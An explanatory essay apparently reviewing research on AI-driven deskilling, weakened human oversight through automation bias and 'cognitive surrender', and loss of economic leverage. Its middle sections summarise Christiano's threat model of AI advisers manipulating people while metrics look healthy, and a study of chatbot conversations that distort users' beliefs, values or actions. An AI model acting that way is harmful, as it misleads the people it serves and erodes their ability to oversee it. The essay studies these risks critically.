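The evidence on learners is stronger, because researchers can randomly decide who gets the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial took place in autumn 2023 in about 50 classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, some with a version that teachers had helped turn into a tutor, and some with only their notes and textbook. Then everyone took an exam without help.

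The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam grades by 17% compared with pupils who had no AI. Many pupils had asked it for solutions and copied them. The tutor raised practice grades by 127% and removed almost all of the harm in the exam, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who had worked without AI. The exam directly followed the practice, so the trial measured what pupils learned from a session and cannot show whether the gap would have lasted for months.

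Adults learning at work show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

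The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes while working and had to resolve them, which probably taught them how to debug. Shen and Tamkin tested a small number of programmers for about an hour, and nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later. The AI assistant was a chatbot that people had to question, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which require less involvement from the user.

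Some results for beginners are more encouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), people who had learned programming with a code generator did about as well when working without it as people who had never had one. They did slightly better a week later, though that could be chance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The researchers compared only six doctors, using past records, so differences between them could easily explain the result.

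The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Teachers used the Gemini tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Google estimates that this equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*. Google was evaluating its own product, but it registered the trial's design in advance.

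This shows that using AI doesn't always make people learn less, but the setting probably mattered. An AI tutor that a teacher brings into lessons may replace very little useful practice, while a student working alone with a chatbot may use it to avoid difficult coursework.

### Giving up, and not noticing

There is less evidence on confidence than on skill, and the closest experiments measure whether people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without. After 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. Participants could skip problems and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign that they did not want to try.

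Participants who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the comparison was unfair, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because they had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with AI could reach that threshold by copying its answers, so more of them remained in the AI group than in the other group.

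A second experiment, with 585 participants, used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. Participants who had used AI then got 71% of answers right, compared with 77% for those who had not. This gap of six percentage points was smaller than the 17 points in the first experiment, but still unlikely to be due to chance. The AI users also skipped more questions (10% compared with 7%), but that difference could be due to chance. So after about ten minutes of AI use, people do somewhat worse on their own, but the evidence that they give up more easily is weak. The participants also had little to lose by giving up, unlike a doctor or a pilot.

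Overconfidence may be more common than lost confidence. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the study of Turkish pupils, reports that those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), some people played a game with AI help and then without it. When playing alone, they did not reliably do better than people who had never had help, but they rated their own success higher. The better they had done with the AI, the worse they tended to do alone. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more realistic, since those who used AI said they had learned less.

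People who mistake the machine's performance for their own don't notice that their skill has faded, so they have no reason to practise it or ask for help. The loss is also hard for employers to see, since the work they receive is as good as ever.

### Use that teaches and use that replaces practice

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they do the reasoning themselves, with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their AI group and sorted the participants by how they used the assistant.

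| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Let it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

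The two people with the highest average score let the AI write the code, as did those who scored 39%, but they then asked about the code until they understood it. So delegating a task does not have to prevent learning, if people put in the effort afterwards. But each group had only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger group. In their second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, participants who explained their reasoning in at least 40% of their messages were the only group that later played better than people who had never had AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026),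 an experiment with logic puzzles, people used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once the AI was removed.

People in these studies chose how to use the AI, so the better results among those who asked for hints may partly reflect the kind of people they were. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who had access to the AI but said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had used AI, so the difference probably comes from the people themselves. Those who didn't use the AI may have been better at fractions, or keener, than the three easy problems at the start could show.

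The Turkish trial avoids this problem because Bastani and colleagues decided who got which chatbot. Of the two groups given chatbots, only the pupils with the plain version did worse in the exam, though the tutor version used an equally powerful model. This is the best evidence that the way people use AI causes the difference. The Sierra Leone result is consistent with this, since pupils there sought to understand the material in over 90% of conversations, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

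Outside experiments, pupils with homework to finish and employees with deadlines often have a reason to prefer an answer to an explanation, which takes longer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in a person's practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. The paper suggests that these contests, which have no equivalent in most jobs, select people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it.

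### The calculator objection

Many skills can be lost without much harm. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and calculators have made this unimportant. Some argue that if AI becomes equally reliable, people can let other skills go and learn something more useful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lends this some support, reporting that studies of earlier technologies mostly count against the fear of deskilling and that people with AI are often more capable than people without it. Handing over a task can also free mental capacity.

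The argument works for calculators because they are almost always right, and anyone who doubts one can buy another for a few dollars. The user also decides what to calculate and what to do with the answer, so somebody who has forgotten long division still fully controls the calculator. An AI system that assesses insurance claims or plans a company's investments lacks some of these features, however accurate it is.

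Shen and Tamkin accept part of the objection. They left questions about writing code out of their quiz because a programmer who forgets syntax can look it up or ask an AI. They tested whether people could read code, understand its concepts and find errors, since people need these skills to supervise a machine that writes code. The AI group did worst on finding errors, a skill to which the calculator argument does not apply.

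*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI help made people more accurate at verifying information while they had it. Over several weeks, however, their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined. Relying on AI to check facts could therefore make people less able to check the AI's own output.

People can sometimes judge a result without being able to produce it. A diner who can't cook can still tell that a soup is too salty, and a programmer can test code that somebody else wrote. Losing a skill therefore weakens oversight mainly where mistakes are hard to see or take years to appear. For example, if a doctor and the software both miss an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, nobody in the room notices the mistake.

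People also need the skills to do a tool's work when it fails. A pilot has to fly the aircraft when the autopilot disconnects, and somebody has to know how to repair the autopilot. In Forster's story, nobody knows how to repair the Machine. These skills are harder to keep when a tool is very reliable, because people get few chances to practise them. A society can still reasonably accept that risk if failures are mild or a second, independent tool is available.

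Some skills are also the basis for learning others. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because children who struggle with them tend to struggle with mathematics later. A calculator may harm a child who hasn't yet learned to understand division, even if it is harmless for an adult who has.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) extends the worry to critical thinking, decision-making and social care. People need to be able to decide what they want and judge whether they are getting it in order to direct any tool, so even a perfectly reliable tool would not help if they lost that ability. But no experiment has come close to showing such a loss. A drop in scores on fraction problems after ten minutes with a chatbot is very different from a population losing the ability to make decisions, and surveys that link frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking cannot show which causes which.

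### Keeping skills alive

Tutors that withhold answers are the best-supported remedy, since they removed most of the harm in the Turkish trial. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Learners can also get around the restriction by opening an ordinary chatbot in another window.

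Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change what people ask for without restricting the AI. In an online experiment, 704 people practised fractions with an assistant that gave full solutions only on request, and then took a test alone. Some received feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full solution and raised their odds of success on the test by about half.

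Other participants could earn 10 points for a correct answer reached with general guidance or no AI, but only 1 point if they requested the full solution. The points had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that people copy answers because they do not realise how much less they learn that way. If that is right, a simple reminder could help many people who want to learn. It would do less for an employee who knows that a skill is fading but has a deadline to meet.

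For people who already have a skill, the obvious remedy is to work regularly without the machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to use autopilot less to preserve their skills, and the US Navy went back to teaching navigation by the stars. The Decoder reported that after the Polish study, experts called for doctors to practise regularly without AI. However, nobody seems to have tested such a schedule for AI users in a controlled trial. The Polish study also gives a reason for caution, because the doctors' detection rate fell even though they were already working without the software about half the time.

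If the doctors had become inattentive, more hours of the same work might not help much. A hospital could instead measure each doctor's detection rate without AI and tell the doctor when it falls, much as Maier and colleagues did with learners. Pilots might gain more from practising navigation and handling instrument failures in a simulator than from another hour of routine manual flying, because they found those tasks hardest.

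Newcomers need practice most, and when they get it matters. In the illustrative model, someone who does 20% of the work by hand for ten years reaches a skill of 0.13. Someone who does all of it by hand for five years and then delegates 80% has a skill of 0.32 after ten years. However, the second person works much more slowly for the first five years and may leave for a rival firm once trained.

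## How human supervision turns into a formality

An employee who checks an AI system's drafts can reject any of them, so a person formally controls every decision. That control is only as good as the employee's chance of noticing a bad draft, which can fall close to zero even if the procedure stays the same. Fading skill is one cause, but supervision can also fail when the supervisor is still an expert.

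### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explains why human supervision can become a formality. Engineers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators are left with the rest, which is mostly long stretches of watching for rare, difficult emergencies and handling them when they happen.

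An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging around its target. An experienced operator who has only watched the automated system for a year becomes more like the novice, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. The system also tends to hand over control when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than normal operation.

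Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over when an alarm sounds has no time for this and has to make decisions with very little information.

People are also bad at monitoring automated systems. Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some managers made operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

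The last difficulty Bainbridge raised would remain even if people never got tired. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions, which she called "an impossible task". The operator can't repeat the calculation in real time, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's opinion.

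Having to take over suddenly is more of a problem for pilots than for office workers. An insurance claim, for example, doesn't get worse while somebody thinks about it. The limits on attention and the difficulty of checking a better decision-maker apply to both. But people don't always become passive. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

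### Why reliable systems get less scrutiny

A supervisor may check a system less often after it has worked well for months. Researchers call this *complacency*. Automation bias, which can persist despite contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of mistake. A nurse might miss a patient's decline because the monitor raised no alarm, or give the wrong dose because the software recommended it.

Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation to see how these effects trade off against the benefits. In routine operation, people performed better when more of the task was automated, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell). But when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves, they tended to perform worse the more automated it had been (−0.34). People also tended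 to know less about what was going on when more was automated (−0.29). These correlations measure how consistently the results changed with automation, and give little indication of how large the changes were.

Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In a hospital, this would be the step from suggesting a diagnosis to recommending a treatment. Among experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure seems to come from only two experiments. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a result consistent with this. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when a computer found and identified targets but left them the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer handled everything.

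These results warrant caution because most of the pooled experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. Earlier findings on drivers are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), with some studies reporting many more glances away from the road and others not. On the other hand, the pooled experiments tested complete breakdowns, which are easy to notice, while a reviewer in an office more often faces a system that keeps running and produces a plausible wrong answer.

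### A better system that lets more errors through

Suppose an insurer's system makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. An attentive reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 4 a year get through. Some years later the system makes 50,000 decisions a year and gets only 0.5% wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 20% of the errors, so 200 a year get through.

| | At first | Later |
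|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Share the system gets wrong | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors before review | 20 | 250 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 20% |
| Errors that reach customers | 4 | 200 |
| Errors that reach customers, per 1,000 decisions | 4 | 4 |

The system has improved, yet 200 errors now reach customers instead of four, mostly because the business has grown. Each customer still runs a 0.4% risk, because the reviewer's decline has exactly cancelled the system's improvement. If the reviewer had stayed attentive, only 50 errors would have got through, so complacency accounts for 150 of the 200.

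This can happen even when the reviewer is attentive. If each check takes ten minutes, the reviewer at first finds an error about every ten hours. Once the system has improved, the reviewer finds one about every 42 hours with the same effort, which is longer than a normal working week. Checking all 50,000 decisions properly would take over 8,000 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. If the insurer pays for no more hours than it did at the start, the reviewer has 12 seconds for each decision.

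Management may mistake the decline for a sign that the system is excellent, because either one can produce a very low rejection rate. The reviewer, who has stopped looking, now rejects 50 decisions out of 50,000. An attentive reviewer would also reject about 50 if the system were wrong only 0.125% of the time, and would miss about a dozen errors.

### Surrendering to a wrong answer

The 20% in this example is invented, but recent experiments suggest it is not absurd. Shaw and Nave (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026) tested how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

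In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. People who had access to it consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

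People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 32% right when it was set to be wrong. Although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own thinking. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still reasoning about the whole.

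The 80% figure probably overstates how many people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people already find tempting, and participants without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some participants may have thought of 10 cents themselves and then seen ChatGPT give the same answer. The drop from 46% to 32% is better evidence, because it compares people with and without the bad advice. Participants in this experiment also earned nothing for correct answers.

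A later experiment addressed this last point by giving some participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and telling them immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in a group without payment or feedback, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. So people can become better at telling good advice from bad, but these participants still accepted most of the wrong advice, even though checking the answers took only a little arithmetic.

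Few supervisors work under such favourable conditions. An insurance reviewer might learn about a mistake a year later, if at all. In another of the experiments, a 30-second time limit, closer to the 12 seconds in the example, made people less accurate whether the chatbot was right or wrong. However, the experiments used puzzles with clear answers and low stakes. Shaw described them as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full picture of everyday use, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

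### When deferring is the right choice

One objection is that people should defer to a more accurate adviser. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. People averaged about 51% with a chatbot that was right half the time, compared with 46% alone. Nobody had warned them that the chatbot had been tampered with, and their past experience of chatbots was probably much better. The test itself is also open to dispute, since *What does the CRT measure?* (Levy, 2022) argues that people may do poorly on such puzzles for rational reasons.

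The insurer's case makes the reply stronger. Suppose each decision is either to pay or to refuse, the system is right 99.5% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 50,000 decisions, the system and the reviewer would disagree about 5,200 times. The system would be right in 4,975 of those cases and the reviewer in 225. A reviewer who overruled the system at every disagreement would increase the number of errors from 250 to 5,000.

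A reviewer who is less accurate than the system, and has no information that the system lacks, should normally let its decision stand. But the 5,200 disagreements include 90% of the system's errors, so the insurer could find most of its errors by having a specialist with more time or better information re-examine about a tenth of its decisions. The reviewer's opinion is useful for choosing which decisions to re-examine, provided that the reviewer forms it before seeing the system's answer.

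Deferring to the system makes sense when someone has measured its accuracy on similar cases and it is accurate about what the person cares about. A reviewer who has information the system lacks, such as what a customer said on the phone, should give the system less weight. The accuracy required also depends on the stakes. An investor can reasonably follow a forecast that is right 99% of the time, but 99% would be far too low for a system that decides whether a missile warning is real.

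The evidence that a system deserves trust comes from people who check it, but each person saves time by relying on everyone else's checks, much as each employer saves money by hiring people whom others have trained. If everyone does this, the evidence gets older and nobody finds out when the system becomes worse or the world changes. People who were right to defer to the system at first can keep doing so long after the reason for it has gone.

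### Steering by what is easy to measure

Managers, regulators and voters rarely review individual decisions. They look at overall figures, such as profits, complaints or crime rates, and intervene when these look bad. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI could make this kind of supervision fail too. The essay's first half describes a slow loss of control in which every indicator looks healthy.

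The argument starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they can't. A campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it helps far more with the first kind of goal than the second. For example, it helps more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime, and more with increasing someone's wealth on paper than with increasing their real control over resources.

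For a while, people can notice that a measure has gone wrong and replace it. If an insurer's system learns to keep complaints down by making the complaint form hard to find, a manager can start measuring something else. Christiano expects this to become too difficult for people as the systems grow more complex, so that they will need AI to design the corrections and will judge those by something easy to measure too. In the future he describes, shareholders own ever more profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking they are influencing the world. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for some time.

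The researcher Carl Shulman objected that such a halfway world would be unstable. He argued that people whose AI systems roughly did what they wanted would use them to build better ones and undo the manipulation, while people who had already lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano accepted that the period might look brief to an onlooker, and thought it more likely than not that people would avoid the catastrophe. The exchange leaves the slow version of the story in some doubt, since it requires AI that is good enough to keep society prosperous but doesn't help repair society's measures.

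There is some evidence that people sometimes approve of things that don't serve them. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed real conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for *situational disempowerment*. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, talk them into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

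The four researchers, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself. They mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, whether or not the user acts on the delusion.

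Researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe type was potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

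Clear signs of harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way that seemed to go against their values, typically by sending a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretting it. These figures probably miss many cases, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

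The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were much lower when users had visibly acted against their values, but still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would have no warning of the problem, which is the situation Christiano describes.

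The ratings don't prove that people want to give up their judgement, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Companies don't train their models on raw ratings alone. The researchers tested a *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering responses were. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

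The link from these conversations to society is more speculative. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that small distortions can compound. Someone who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances that fit it, and may drift away from what they value without noticing. Competition from human-AI teams could then spread this drift to important work. But the researchers acknowledge that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could happen with or without widespread situational disempowerment.

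### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge thought that if a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them using methods and a pace the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. This would help, but the company would give up part of the advantage it bought the computer for, and a rival may not do the same. She concluded that the response to a failure must be automatic when there are only seconds to act, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

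When there are large numbers of routine decisions, carefully reviewing a random sample is usually better than glancing at all of them. The insurer could check 2,000 of its 50,000 decisions thoroughly in about 330 hours. The sample would contain about ten errors, of which attentive reviewers would find eight. This would give the insurer a reasonable estimate of how often its system goes wrong, which it could not get from the 50 rejections. But the errors in the other 48,000 decisions would remain, and the sample would probably miss rare disasters. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of turning up in it.

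The insurer could also test its reviewers by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Bainbridge warned that if engineers made a computer fail more often, operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted might prevent this loss of trust, and would give them the prompt feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants.

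Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Addy Osmani explains that people who never formed a view of their own have nothing to compare the AI's answer with. Deciding independently also keeps reviewers in practice. However, each claim would again take the 30 minutes it took before automation, so the insurer could do this only for a sample or for the most important claims. Reviewers under pressure might also enter a quick guess, just as plant operators wrote down numbers without reading them. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made every decision themselves anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer.

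The people affected by a decision can also do some of the checking. A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim knows the facts and has a strong reason to look closely. European data protection law gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so adding a person who merely passes the score on does not necessarily exempt the decision from the law.

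Appeals reveal only some kinds of error. A customer who received too much money is unlikely to complain, and a patient with an undetected growth does not know there is anything to contest. People also need to know the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it, and getting those reasons has been a recurring difficulty with automated welfare systems. If the employee who hears the appeal consults the same software, the customer may get the same answer again.

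Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the most explicit legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or price life insurance. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

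These requirements go well beyond a stop button, which the captain in *WALL-E* had. But they mostly cover what overseers must be able to do, and don't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The reviewer who misses 80% of errors could have excellent training and full authority to reject them. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately. Two reviewers who each caught 20% of errors would together catch 36% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they trusted the system for the same reasons.

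An amendment has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. An employer who starts using software to rank job applicants now will have about a year to get used to trusting it before Article 14 applies.

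## How people lose economic leverage

When an insurer's reviewers stop checking, other people can still put pressure on the company. Customers can switch to a rival, and employees can quit, strike or refuse to do something they think is wrong. But employees have leverage only while the insurer needs their work, and most customers can afford insurance only because an employer pays them for theirs. If AI did all this work, people could lose both kinds of leverage at once, however skilled they were.

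Kulveit and colleagues list other ways people deliberately steer the economy, such as boycotts, donations and choosing which industries to work in. A company that most people would be ashamed to work for may struggle to recruit today, but it could easily use competent AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues attach more weight to the implicit influence people have simply by doing most of the buying, hiring and investing.

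### How much of the economy depends on wages

Kulveit and colleagues start from the United States, where labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) and consumer spending makes up about 70%. They call labour's share remarkably stable for over a century. The two shares overlap because one describes who receives the country's income and the other how it is spent. Consumers also spend pensions, benefits and investment income, so if wages fell, consumer spending would not fall as far.

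Official measures now put labour's share lower. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Commerce Department, which measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, reported 49.6% for the third quarter. This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). These measures cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently, so together they don't show a fall from 60% to 49.6%.

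Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that labour's share of income in US businesses outside farming fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The share was mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010, so most of the decline on this measure came long before ChatGPT. Pay can still rise as labour's share falls if the economy grows fast enough.

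### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled how wages would change as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can.

Suppose settling an insurance claim takes ten tasks, and machines do all but one. If the insurer buys more machines and settles more claims, it needs more people for the remaining task, and their wages rise. But the people who used to do the other nine tasks now compete for that job too. If there are too many workers for the work available, the wage falls to what it would cost to have a machine do the same amount of work. Wages therefore depend on whether investment, which gives workers more machines to work alongside, keeps up with automation, which crowds them into fewer tasks.

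Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the stock of capital (machines, buildings and computers), with the amount of labour fixed at 1. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage is

0.5 × (1 − a)² ÷ [a²/K + (1 − a)²]²

for as long as K is greater than a/(1 − a). Beyond that point labour is no longer scarce, and the wage stays at 0.5, the same as the return on a unit of capital. Their simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and K at 4.6, which gives a wage of 1.40 and a labour share of 66%. The table sets that starting wage at 100 and shows what the formula gives for other combinations.

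| Share of tasks automated | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 181 |
| 82% | 36 | 243 |
| 90% | 36 | 122 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Without new investment, wages fall by almost two thirds by the time machines can do 82% of tasks, even though only people can do the rest. With four times the capital, workers at that point earn more than twice as much as at the start, but their wages then drop quickly and reach their lowest level when machines can do about 95% of tasks. Pay could therefore rise for years until shortly before it collapses.

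Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, in which capital grows as people save.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in five years | All tasks | Collapse after about three years |
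| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year |

The last scenario shows that wages can collapse without full automation, a point that *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also stresses. Scarce natural resources could also lower wages. When Korinek and Suh assumed that a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages in their model peaked after about ten years, even at the business-as-usual pace of automation.

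Korinek and Suh took the five and 20 years from an estimate Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, and their scenarios are not forecasts of when AI will do every job. The scenarios also don't show who would suffer, because the model has one representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. After the collapse, the economy settles into growth of 18% a year, so this household becomes very rich, but a real family that owned no capital would get only the low wage.

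### Less influence, or too little to live on

In the economy, *relative* disempowerment would look like prosperity. As labour's share of income fell towards zero, people might live well on investments or state payments, and GDP would grow fast. But AI systems would control a growing share of economic decisions and resources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building vast computing facilities for purposes unrelated to people.

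People could suffer *absolute* disempowerment even if their incomes kept rising. Suppose a family earns $50,000 and spends $20,000 of it on housing, food and energy. Its income doubles to $100,000, but AI companies bid up the prices of land and electricity until the same necessities cost $120,000. The family can no longer afford to live as it did, although it could buy far more of anything that needs little land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies might stop maintaining supply chains for goods that only people use, once people account for a small part of demand.

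Both outcomes require people to lose their share of total income, and falling wages alone do not ensure that. Somebody owns the machines.

### Living as owners

The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that he describes as very rough. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but gives several reasons why they could keep their economic power:

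1. If AI systems own nothing and earn nothing, all income is capital income, and it goes to the human owners of capital.
2. If AI systems do earn wages, these may fall to subsistence level, which for an AI means roughly the cost of running it. Companies can quickly make more computing power and so add more AI workers, who compete with one another.
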